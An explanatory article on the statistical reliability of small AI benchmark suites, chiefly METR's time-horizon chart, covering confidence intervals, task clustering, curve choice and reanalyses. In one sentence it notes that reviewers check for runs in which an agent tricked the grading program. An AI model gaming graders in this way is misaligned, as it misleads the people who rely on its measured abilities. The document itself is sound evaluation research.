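# How reliable small benchmark suites are as measures of AI progress

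## How a set of test tasks becomes a chart of AI progress

An AI benchmark is a test that gives many AI systems the same fixed set of tasks, called a task suite, so that people can compare their scores. Some suites contain thousands of short exam questions. Others contain a few hundred tasks or fewer, because each task can take a skilled person hours, and someone has to write it, check it and try it out.

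The best-known chart from a small suite comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it. For each leading AI system, the chart shows the length of software task the system can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The *New York Times* has compared the curve to Moore's law, the decades-long doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data by two statisticians. Unlike a transistor count, each point on METR's chart is a statistical estimate that depends on which tasks METR chose, how it timed people and what curve it fitted.

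### Why raw percentages make poor progress charts

The simplest benchmark result is a score, usually the share of tasks that a system completes. Most suites use automatic scoring, in which a program grades the work, for example by running software tests on code that the AI system wrote. Automatic scoring is inexpensive and consistent, but it only works where a program can check whether the system succeeded.

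An AI system's percentage score depends heavily on the mix of easy and hard tasks. Kwa and colleagues scored the same AI systems on three collections of tasks. On 66 very short ones, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 95% and Anthropic's much later Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 100%. On 97 tasks that take people between a minute and about 30 hours, the two systems scored 1% and 58%. On seven research tasks of eight hours each, they scored 0% and 4%. The very short tasks and the research tasks each show little progress between the two systems, because both scored near the maximum on the former and near zero on the latter. Pooling all the tasks still leaves the score dependent on the mix. With every task counted equally, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed roughly 72% of the three collections combined, but only about 54% without the very short tasks.

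Percentages also become less informative near 0% and 100%. A suite is saturated when the best systems solve so much of it that it no longer separates them. A system that scores 99% may be slightly better than one that scores 97%, or vastly better. At the low end, GPT-3, from 2020, scored zero on everything except the very short tasks, so the longer tasks could not distinguish it from a weaker system. Some benchmark builders worsen this problem by keeping only questions that the best systems of the day fail, so scores start near zero, which distorts any comparison with people.

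When one suite saturates, researchers move to a harder one, and scores start low again. Readers can't tell from the percentages alone how 60% on the new suite compares with 95% on the old one.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

METR put tasks of every difficulty on one scale, based on how long a skilled person takes, or is estimated to take, to complete each task. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) describes this as a common currency for comparing very different kinds of tasks.

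There is also reason to expect that tasks that take humans longer will be harder for AI systems. METR's 2025 blog post *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* observes that AI systems often seem to have the skills for single steps but struggle to string many steps together. Longer tasks usually have more steps. In the March 2025 data, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 83% of the variation in average success rates across tasks.

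Tasks that take people longer are not always harder for AI, though. *Is there a half-life* notes that AI systems still fail some simple puzzles about space or physical objects that people solve in moments, and quickly finish some jobs that would take people an extremely long time. METR's scale works only to the extent that such cases are rare in the suite.

### The tasks

METR drew its tasks from three sources. The shortest are 66 "software atomic actions" (SWAA), single steps that take a person between one and about 30 seconds. METR wrote them to measure old systems such as GPT-2, which fail at anything longer. Most of the tasks come from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), which covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. The rest come from RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning research problems, each with a nominal length of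 eight hours.

| Human time | Example task | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names | SWAA |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | HCAST |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | HCAST |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data between two formats, working out the rules from examples | HCAST |
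| 8 hours | Make a program that tests trading strategies about 30 times faster by writing custom code for a graphics processor | HCAST |
| 8 hours | Shorten the running time of a script that trains a language model, without changing its behaviour | RE-Bench |

The March 2025 suite, TH1, had 170 tasks: the 66 short ones, 97 from HCAST and 7 from RE-Bench. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* introduced its replacement, TH1.1, which has 228 tasks: the same 66 short ones, 157 from HCAST and 5 from RE-Bench. Most published reanalyses use one of these two suites. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) followed with a third suite, TH2, in November 2026.

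A task in this sense has to be one coherent piece of work. METR explains on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one. METR has in mind something more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

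### How METR times people

For HCAST and RE-Bench, METR hired professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. They worked in the same computer environment as the AI systems while METR recorded their screens. On HCAST they earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. METR's own staff did the SWAA tasks in a web application that could time answers that took only a second or two.

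Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 attempts by people, totalling 2,529 hours. People often failed the longer tasks, succeeding in 286 of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. METR excludes the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people took 30 and 120 minutes, the geometric mean is the square root of 30 × 120, or 60 minutes, whereas the ordinary average is 75. METR prefers the geometric mean because completion times vary more by ratios than by fixed amounts, so one very slow person would dominate an ordinary average.

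RE-Bench is an exception because people had a fixed eight hours to get the best result they could. METR therefore assigns each RE-Bench task a length of eight hours and uses the average human result as the pass mark.

Some tasks have no usable human timings, so METR relies on expert estimates for them. Nguyen and Fithian put the share of such tasks in TH1.1 at 29%. ErnestScribbler (2026) points out in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that the later steps of the calculation treat every human time as exact, whether it came from several timed attempts or from one expert's estimate.

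### From repeated runs to a fitted curve

A language model on its own only produces text, so METR connects it to a scaffold, a program that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. The model and scaffold together are called an agent. Because an agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, METR runs it several times on every task, about eight in the 2025 paper and six under its later procedure. Reviewers also look for runs in which the agent tricked the grading program instead of doing the work.

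METR then scores each run as a success or failure. Many tasks are already pass-or-fail. For tasks with graded scores, METR sets a threshold that represents human performance and counts anything below it as a failure. METR also reduces the weight of tasks that resemble each other. Each task in a family of n similar tasks gets a weight of 1/√n, so nine similar tasks count as much as three unrelated ones.

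METR then fits a curve to each agent's results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the probability that the agent completes a task, and t is the human time of that task. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. METR estimates h and β from the agent's successes and failures. When t equals h, the logarithms cancel and σ(0) is one half, so h is the task length at which the agent's estimated probability of success is 50%. The parameter β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

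The time horizon is the human time of tasks that an AI system is predicted to complete with a stated probability. The 50% horizon is simply h. Other horizons follow from the same curve, most easily in terms of odds:

p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β

An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1. Setting the right-hand side to 4 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, h(1/4)^(1/β).

METR estimated that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, has a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong (tdo, 2025). So h is 137 minutes. With β = 0.8, a value chosen here for illustration, the 80% horizon is 137 × (1/4)^(1/0.8) ≈ 137 × 0.177, or about 24 minutes, which is close to METR's figure. The same curve gives GPT-5 about a 27% chance of completing an eight-hour task.

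The formula gives a horizon of 26 seconds at 99% success. The suite has almost no tasks of that length, since most SWAA tasks take under 15 seconds and most HCAST tasks take more than four minutes. This helps explain why METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

The approach borrows from item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate the difficulty of tasks and the ability of test-takers from the same results. METR's version is simpler because it assumes that a task's difficulty is the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it, instead of estimating difficulty from the results. This assumption lets METR express an agent's ability in minutes and hours instead of abstract points.

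### From the curve to the chart

METR plots each system's 50% horizon against the date its developer announced the system. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so each doubling covers the same distance, whether from one minute to two or from one hour to two. Steady doubling therefore appears as a straight line, and the slope of the line gives the doubling time, which is how long the best measured time horizon takes to double.

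In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Their estimate was 212 days per doubling, or about 3.3-fold growth each year, with a 95% confidence interval (a range of values compatible with the data) of 171 to 249 days. The interval mostly reflects which tasks happened to be in the suite. GPT-2 could manage only tasks that take a person a few seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading system in the first version of the paper, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes.

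As Nguyen and Fithian stress, release dates play no part in fitting the individual curves, so the method does not build the straight line into the data. The 80% horizons doubled every 213 days, nearly the same rate as the 50% horizons. This agreement supports the trend less than it may seem to, because both horizons come from the same fitted curve. If β is similar for all systems, the 80% horizon is about the same fraction of the 50% horizon for each one, so the two must grow at about the same rate.

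A system's horizon is also hard to estimate unless the suite contains both tasks the system completes and tasks it fails, as the newsletter Understanding AI explains. The newest and strongest systems complete most of the suite, so their points on the chart depend on the few dozen longest tasks. TH1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the suite "nearly saturated" within a month of its release.

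### What a time horizon is not

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task, not how long the AI system works unattended. According to METR, the agent is typically several times faster than a person on tasks it completes, partly because it often writes a program in one go where a person would build it by trial and error. An agent could also run all night on a task that takes a person ten minutes and still fail. Misreadings are common enough that MIT Technology Review remarked on them and blamed the complexity of the measures, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

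A model can fail tasks shorter than its horizon and complete longer ones. METR reports results for GPT-5 on tasks close to its horizon, which take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The same system can therefore always succeed on one task and always fail on another of similar length, so the horizon estimate depends on how many of each the suite contains.

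The human times come from skilled people who had no background knowledge of the project behind each task. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. An employee who knows the code well might finish the same work much sooner, so a system with an eight-hour horizon does not necessarily match a day's work by such an employee.

### Two separate questions

Whether the chart is reliable is really two questions, and evidence on one often says little about the other.

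A different set of tasks of the same kind would give somewhat different horizons. Nguyen and Fithian treat METR's tasks as a sample from a much larger pool of possible tasks and define the true horizon as a property of the whole pool. Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope of their line than in any single point, because a suite with too many easy tasks would raise the horizons of all systems together. In practice, the pool is vaguely defined. When METR released TH1.1, it acknowledged that it had no rigid criteria for selecting tasks and that the new tasks probably differed slightly in kind from the old ones.

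A larger sample cannot show whether tasks of this kind represent the work people care about. Ten thousand programming puzzles would yield a very precise horizon for programming puzzles and no information about legal work. The question involves task coverage (how much of the work people care about a suite includes), construct validity (whether a score measures the ability it is said to measure), and predictive validity (whether a score predicts performance outside the test). Newsroom America reports that the central issue for MIT Technology Review was how far progress on automatically checkable tasks carries over to work where success is harder to measure.

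The 2025 paper describes how METR's tasks differ from ordinary work. All of them are scored automatically, and none involves dealing with other people or other AI agents. Few penalize a single mistake, and the environment rarely changes while the agent is working. To estimate how much these differences matter, Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 such features, which they called "messiness". After adjusting for task length, each additional feature lowered the average success rate by about 8 percentage points. Success rates still rose at a similar pace on messier and cleaner tasks, which is some evidence that the trend is not limited to tidy problems. But the average task had only 3.2 of the 16 features and none had more than 8, whereas Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15.

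## What statistical theory says about small sets of tasks

Nguyen and Fithian treat METR's tasks as a sample from a larger pool. This is a standard statistical approach, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies it to AI benchmarks in general. Under this approach, a system's score on the suite is an estimate of its success rate on the whole pool, and sampling theory gives the likely size of the error. METR chose its tasks rather than drawing them at random, so the errors calculated below are a best case.

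### The error in a success rate

If a system completes a share p of n independent tasks, the standard error of that share (roughly, the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate) is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate. For a system that completes half of 228 tasks (the number in TH1.1), the standard error is 3.3 percentage points and the interval is 50% ± 6.5 points. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks, or 912.

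A system that completes 7 of 14 tasks could have a true success rate anywhere from roughly 27% to 73%. This interval comes from the Wilson method, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends for small samples. Fourteen is the number of decisive tasks that the critic shash42 counted in *How to game the METR plot*, a 2025 LessWrong post.

The usual formula gives a similar interval here, 24% to 76%, but it is unreliable for very high and very low scores. If a system completes 14 of 14 tasks, p(1 − p) is zero, so the interval has zero width, even though 14 successes can't prove that the system never fails. The Wilson interval runs from 78% to 100%.

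Bowyer and colleagues tested several ways to calculate confidence intervals, using simulated results for which they knew each system's true success rate. They generated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions and counted how often each method's interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. Intervals from the bootstrap, a method that resamples the data, were also too narrow. The Wilson method and a simple Bayesian method came close to their stated confidence even on the smallest tests.

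Miller recommends the usual formula. The disagreement is mostly about benchmark size, because the central limit theorem (the "CLT" in the title of the 2025 paper) justifies the formula only when there are many questions. Bowyer and colleagues accept it for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but argue that benchmarks of difficult, specialized work are rarely that large because they cost so much to build. One collection of 510 annotated legal contracts cost an estimated $2 million.

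Understated standard errors seem to be common in practice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing (2026) that typical evaluation pipelines for language models report standard errors 40% to 60% smaller than they should be.

### From success rates to hours

An error of a few points in a success rate becomes a much larger error in a time horizon. On tasks of a fixed length t, METR's curve gives

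h = t × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

Suppose β is 0.8 and a system succeeds on half of the tasks of length t, so its horizon is t. If its success rate on those tasks rises by 12 percentage points, to 62%, the odds of success rise from 1 to 1.63, and the horizon lengthens by a factor of 1.63^1.25, or about 1.8.

The same formula converts the 14-task interval into hours. A success rate of 73%, or odds of 2.7 to 1, lengthens the horizon about 3.5 times, and a rate of 27% shortens it by the same factor. With only those 14 tasks, a measured horizon of four hours would be compatible with a true horizon anywhere from about 70 minutes to 14 hours.

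A β of 0.8 is realistic for METR's data. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which implies a β between about 0.8 and 1. A steeper curve, with β = 1, would reduce the margin of error from the 14 tasks somewhat, to a factor of 2.7 in either direction.

METR's suite has far more than 14 tasks, but most of them reveal little about any one system's horizon. In a logistic model, the information a run provides about h is proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest when the system is equally likely to succeed or fail. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, another LessWrong critique, gives this as the reason METR's intervals are wide.

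GPT-5 has a horizon of 137 minutes. At β = 0.8, the curve gives it a 99.4% chance of success on a 15-second task, so a run on that task provides about one fortieth as much information as a run on a task at the horizon. If the curve is right, the 66 very short tasks together provide less information about GPT-5's horizon than two tasks of around two hours would.

METR's intervals are consistent with this arithmetic. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa writes that they have usually extended by about a factor of two in each direction, and further for the newest systems. At β = 0.8, about 50 independent tasks at a system's horizon would give intervals a factor of two wide in each direction, so METR's suite of around 200 tasks of all lengths locates a typical horizon about as precisely as 50 tasks at that horizon would.

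Alexander Barry reached a similar figure for TH1.1 in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a March 2026 note for METR. Barry considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in the horizons, ahead of the choice of curve.

### Why rerunning the same tasks helps little

Six runs on each of 14 tasks make 84 results, but those results are worth much less than 84 different tasks. Miller shows why by splitting the variance of a score (the square of its standard error) into two parts:

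variance = (V + W/K)/n

V measures how much the system's chance of success varies from task to task. W is the average variation between runs on the same task, and K is the number of runs per task. More runs per task shrink only the part that comes from W.

V is large on METR's tasks. GPT-5's even three-way split on tasks near its horizon (always, never or sometimes solved) is an example. If it succeeds half the time on the tasks it sometimes solves, V is 1/6 and W is 1/12. The standard error for 14 such tasks then depends on the number of runs as follows:

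| Runs per task | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13.4 points |
| 6 | 11.4 points |
| Unlimited | 10.9 points |

Someone who mistook the 84 runs for 84 independent tasks would calculate a standard error of 5.5 points, about half the correct figure.

Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the suite, with all of an agent's runs on a task having the same outcome in 83% of cases. Some agreement is inevitable, because many tasks are very easy or very hard for a given system. But if the runs were independent and an agent's chance of success depended only on how long the task takes a human, all the runs would match in only about 60% of cases. Tasks of the same length evidently differ a lot in how hard they are for AI. Later runs on a task mostly repeat the result of the first, so one of Nguyen and Fithian's statistical models gives them less weight.

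Lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters its choice of words, does not help either. Miller gives the example of a true-or-false test on which a model's chances of answering correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At zero temperature the model always gives its more likely answer, so it gets each question always right or always wrong. W falls to zero, but V triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The error of a single pass through the test stays the same, and repeated runs can no longer reduce it.

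### Related tasks

The formula for the standard error also assumes that the tasks are independent of each other. Many suites contain groups of similar tasks, and a system that can do one member of a group can often do the others. If tasks come in groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the score grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

When ρ is 0, the grouping does no harm. When ρ is 1, each group is worth a single task.

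Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how the number of templates used to make a set of school mathematics problems affects the reliability of scores. Across draws of 100 problems, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when the problems came from only 10 templates. Results on problems from the same template had a correlation of about 0.74, so adding a tenth problem from a template made the score almost no more precise.

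Qiu also examined SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 repair tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. These real programming tasks were much less alike, with a correlation of about 0.04 within a project. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects were only as informative as about 26 drawn at random.

The 228 tasks of TH1.1 belong to 79 families, an average of just under three each. If all the tasks in a family behaved identically, the suite would be equivalent to about 79 independent tasks, and the margin of error for a score of 50% would widen from ±6.5 points to ±11. The true margin lies between the two.

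METR accounts for task families by calculating its intervals with a bootstrap, which simulates new suites by resampling the existing one. For each simulated suite, METR draws families at random, allowing repeats, then draws tasks within those families and runs within those tasks. It then refits the curve and records the horizon. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times for their trend. The interval spans the middle 95% of the results. Drawing by family keeps the method from counting near-duplicate tasks as independent evidence.

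A bootstrap resamples only the groups in the data, so it understates the error when there are few of them. In Qiu's tests on the mathematics problems, 95% intervals from a bootstrap over templates contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates, but only 85% with 10. On SWE-bench Verified, the intervals contained the true score 53% of the time with two projects and never with one. METR's 79 families are a reasonable number for the whole suite, but the longest tasks come from fewer families, so the intervals for the strongest systems are more likely to be too narrow.

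Qiu proposes estimating the correlation within groups from other data, such as earlier systems' results, and widening the intervals accordingly. For single-attempt scores on tests drawn from few groups, this brought the intervals' coverage to between 93% and 98% on both benchmarks.

### Comparing two systems

When two systems take the same test, chance in the selection of tasks affects both scores. For example, if the suite happens to contain too many easy tasks, both systems score too high, and the difference between their scores changes less than either score. Miller therefore recommends paired comparison, which takes the difference between the two systems' scores on each task and calculates the standard error from those differences.

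Pairing two systems' results task by task helps more when the systems tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. If their results have equal variance and a correlation of r, pairing multiplies the variance of the difference between their average scores by 1 − r. The average correlation between the agents that Kwa and colleagues tested was about 0.73. At that level, pairing cuts the standard error of the difference roughly in half. Two systems on METR's chart can therefore have overlapping intervals even when there is strong evidence that one is better.

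In the January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa more cautiously calls the errors for such comparisons only "a bit smaller". One likely reason is that much of the agreement comes from every agent doing better on short tasks than on long ones, which the fitted curve already accounts for.

Even with pairing, a benchmark needs many tasks to detect small differences. Miller calculates that a test needs 969 questions to detect a true difference of 3 points 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. This assumes that the paired differences have a variance of 1/9 and that there is no randomness between runs. Miller concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions. On the same assumptions, 228 tasks can detect a difference of about 6 points, and 14 tasks can detect one of about 25 points.

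For small paired samples, Bowyer and colleagues again found the usual intervals too narrow. They recommend a Bayesian method that models the pairing, or a simpler one that ignores it and gives somewhat wider intervals.

### Errors in levels and errors in trends

A twofold error is serious when estimating what one system can do, but it matters much less for the slope of a long trend line, because at the end of the line it adds or removes only one doubling, however many the line contains.

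The table compares a long period with a short one. The first row approximates METR's measurements from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a rise of about 10.5 doublings. The second row describes a hypothetical year with three doublings.

| Period | Measured rise | Doubling time | If the last horizon is really half as long | If it is really twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six years | 2 seconds to 50 minutes | 6.8 months | 7.5 months | 6.2 months |
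| One year | 1 hour to 8 hours | 4 months | 6 months | 3 months |

The error changes the estimated doubling time by about a tenth over six years, but over one year it is the difference between estimates of fourfold and sixteenfold annual growth.

Kwa and colleagues at METR ran into this problem in their early work, which used systems from 2023 and 2024 and only the longer tasks. Horizons seemed to double about every six months, but about every three months when they looked at the 2024 systems alone. Adding the SWAA tasks let them extend the trend back to 2019.

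Errors that raise or lower every horizon by the same factor don't change the slope. But the horizons of systems released years apart depend on different tasks. GPT-2's horizon depends on tasks of a few seconds and GPT-5's on tasks of a few hours. If a suite's long tasks happen to be easy for their length and its short ones hard, the later horizons will be too high, the earlier ones too low, and the slope too steep.

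When METR replaced its TH1 task suite with TH1.1, its time-horizon estimates fell for two versions of GPT-4 and rose for GPT-5. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although most of the systems' new estimates lay within their old confidence intervals.

An error in the slope usually shifts a forecast more than an error in the level. Kwa and colleagues give the example of forecasting when a system will reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, starting from OpenAI's o1, which has a horizon of 39 minutes. That takes about eight doublings, or 4.8 years at 218 days each. The date would be 0.6 years later if o1's true horizon were half as long, but 4.8 years later if the doubling time were twice as long.

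In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a 2026 reanalysis, Jonas Moss argues that METR's horizons are too long because they describe a task of typical difficulty for its length, but finds that correcting them moves forecasts by no more than about a year. At Moss's estimate of 4.3 months per doubling, even a tenfold error in the horizons would shift forecasts by only about 14 months.

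A six-year average changes slowly, which makes it stable but also a poor guide to whether progress sped up or slowed down last year. Estimating the current pace requires a short stretch of the trend line, where a few misjudged tasks can change the answer.

### Short versions of large benchmarks

Large benchmarks are expensive to run on every new system, so researchers have looked for small subsets that reproduce the full score. Qiu cites *tinyBenchmarks* (Polo and colleagues, 2024) as an example of reducing the number of questions needed for a given accuracy.

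Such methods rely on many questions being redundant. If almost every system that solves one question also solves another, a tester can drop one of them and predict its result from the other. Researchers first apply item response theory to many systems' results on the full benchmark to estimate how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong systems from weak ones. They then choose a small set that covers the range of difficulty, run a new system on that set, and estimate its score on the remaining questions.

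Adaptive testing chooses each question based on the answers so far, as some computerized exams do. A system that has just solved a question of medium difficulty gets a harder one. The test soon settles on questions that the system has about an even chance of solving, where p(1 − p) is largest and each answer is most informative. Kwa and colleagues cite Song and Flach (2021) on using adaptive testing to make machine-learning benchmarks efficient, and suggest that measuring how informative each task is could help in designing future suites.

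Using existing data on task difficulty can make a small test noticeably more precise. In Qiu's analysis of SWE-bench Verified, scores on 40 randomly chosen tasks had a standard deviation of 7.1 points. When Qiu used other systems' results to restore the proper balance of easy, medium and hard tasks, the standard deviation fell to about 5.5 points, roughly what 67 randomly chosen tasks would give.

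A short version of a benchmark aims to reproduce the full benchmark's score, so at best it gives the same number for less money. It doesn't widen task coverage, so even a perfect 40-task version of SWE-bench Verified would not test programming languages other than Python. The full benchmark's sampling error also remains. If a subset exactly matched a system's 50% score on a 228-task suite, that score would still be uncertain by ±6.5 points as an estimate for the wider population of tasks.

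The method can also mispredict a new system's full score, even if it worked well on every earlier system. The subset contains questions that were informative about those systems, and a new system with different strengths may not fit the same pattern.

Adaptive testing could save METR many runs of strong agents on tasks that take a person a few seconds. It could do little to improve the newest points on METR's chart, because that requires more tasks that the best systems solve about half the time. Those tasks are long and scarce. TH1 had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had to add new ones to raise that number in TH1.1.

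## Reanalyses of the same test results

METR publishes its run results and a human completion time for each task, so anyone can repeat the calculation with different statistical methods. Such reanalyses show how much the chart depends on METR's choice of curve, on errors in the human times and on a few influential tasks. They can't show whether METR picked the right tasks, because they all use the same tasks.

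The newest systems are the most sensitive to these choices. In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry recalculated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, then the highest point on the chart, in several ways:

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Cap all human times at 8 hours | 10 to 11 hours |
| Count every run on tasks under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
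| Use the same slope, β, for all systems | about 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Correct for random errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Use private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Use private tasks only and correct for random errors | 5 hours 20 minutes |

Every change in the table shortens the horizon, but every result falls within METR's 95% confidence interval. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives that interval as 5.3 to 66 hours, which is wide enough to include the result of almost any reasonable analysis.

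### The choice of curve

The 12-hour figure already includes one correction. Until 3 March 2026, METR's software penalized steep curves when fitting them to the results, a technique called regularization. Barry describes this as a mistake because it made every curve too shallow. A shallower curve raises a strong system's 50% horizon, since TH1.1 has few tasks longer than that horizon, and none over 30 hours, to constrain the far end of the curve. Removing the penalty cut recent 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones.

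A few failures on very easy tasks can also flatten the whole curve. METR's formula predicts almost certain success on tasks of a few seconds, but AI systems occasionally fail them, and the fitting method heavily penalizes confident predictions that turn out wrong. To demonstrate this, Barry changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. This improved Opus 4.6's record, but its 50% horizon fell by a quarter, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours.

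Barry then tried 11 alternatives to METR's curve. One allowed for a 1-in-200 chance of failure even on the easiest task. Others approached certainty more slowly, or assumed no particular shape and averaged results on tasks of similar length. For recent systems, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

Barry compared several curves by leaving out one family of tasks at a time, fitting each curve to the rest and predicting the missing results. A logistic curve with the same slope for every system predicted best, and it gives Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes. METR estimates a separate slope for each system, but Barry's test suggests that separate slopes add more noise than information.

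Researchers have also used the shape of the curve to make claims about how AI agents fail. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* proposed that an agent has a constant risk of failure for each minute of human work in the task. The agent's chance of success would then halve each time the task grew by the length of its 50% horizon, and its 80% horizon would be about a third as long as its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons only a quarter to a sixth as long as the 50% horizons. Ord, who wrote the half-life paper, later concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on, after Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to the data.

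Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the curve of average success against task length isn't enough to establish whether an agent's risk of failure falls during a task. Suppose the risk is constant within each task, but some tasks are much riskier than others. The long tasks that the agent completes are mostly the less risky ones, so average success falls more slowly with length than it would if all tasks were equally risky. The curve would look the same if the risk fell during each task.

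Repeated runs partly reveal this variation. If tasks of equal length were equally hard and β were 0.8, the horizon at which an agent succeeds four times out of four would be about eight times shorter than its ordinary 50% horizon. In a refit by Merlet Echavarría (2026), which Zhao cites, it was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. Agents therefore repeat their successes more reliably than METR's curve suggests, but mostly on the tasks that suit them.

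Even repeated runs can't show how the risk of failure changes during a task unless the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task. METR's data include only final outcomes, so they can't be used to test this assumption. Zhao tested a version of it in four experiments with two openly available models. When a task had twice as many steps, the models did worse even on the opening steps, which were the same in both versions.

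### Human time and difficulty for AI

METR's formula assumes that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption in their October 2026 reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Their simpler model is

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

where α is the system's ability and f converts human time into difficulty. METR's approach amounts to making f a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian instead use a spline, a smooth curve that can bend to follow the data, and require only that it never falls. All systems share the same spline. Barry had tried a separate spline for each system, without beating the simpler curves. A second model by Nguyen and Fithian uses item response theory to estimate the difficulty of each task as well, so two tasks of the same length can differ.

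In this reanalysis, difficulty rises roughly in a straight line as tasks get longer over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. A system that can do 3-minute tasks therefore needs only a small improvement to do 30-minute tasks. Getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours is much harder, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

On all 12 measures that Nguyen and Fithian used, both models predicted results on unseen task families better than the logistic curve with a shared slope. Most of the improvement came from systems of the GPT-4 era with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of their new horizons lie outside METR's 95% intervals. The three models nearly agree for the strongest systems, so the flat stretch is more of a problem for the middle of the chart than for its newest points.

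Nguyen and Fithian also compared METR's horizons with the abilities, α, from their second model. Ability has no natural unit, so they shifted and stretched its scale to match the logarithm of METR's horizons as closely as possible. The match was almost perfect (R² = 0.996). METR's horizons agree more closely with these abilities than with the horizons from the same model.

This happens because METR's formula uses a system's results on every task, including those far from its horizon. The flat stretch covers only part of the range, so assuming a straight line distorts the estimate of overall ability only slightly, though it does distort the conversion from ability into minutes. For example, a modest gain in ability could take a system from 4-minute tasks to 15-minute tasks. METR's line would convert the same gain into a smaller increase in minutes, so the estimated gain in ability would be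 about right but the task length would be wrong.

METR's chart can therefore be a good record of ability on this suite even where its labels in minutes are wrong. Nguyen and Fithian argue that if the relationship is curved, METR's number is still a useful measure of ability but should not be called a time horizon.

Similarly, shash42's December 2025 critique, *How to game the METR plot*, recovered METR's trend using horizons calculated only from each system's overall success rate and the list of task lengths, with β fixed at 0.7. This has to happen in a logistic fit with a fixed slope, because the best-fitting curve is the one that predicts as many successes as the system achieved, so the horizon doesn't depend on which tasks the system solved.

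shash42 concluded that horizons may add little to ordinary benchmark accuracy. That is largely true for ranking systems on one suite. The human times still do something that accuracy can't, which is to put the scores on a scale that has no maximum and that people can interpret.

### Errors in the human times

METR's analysis treats the human times as exact, although 29% of those in TH1.1 are experts' estimates. Barry measured the errors by comparing different people's times on the same task, and by comparing experts' estimates with later timings. About 80% of individual timings were within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of estimates were within a factor of four.

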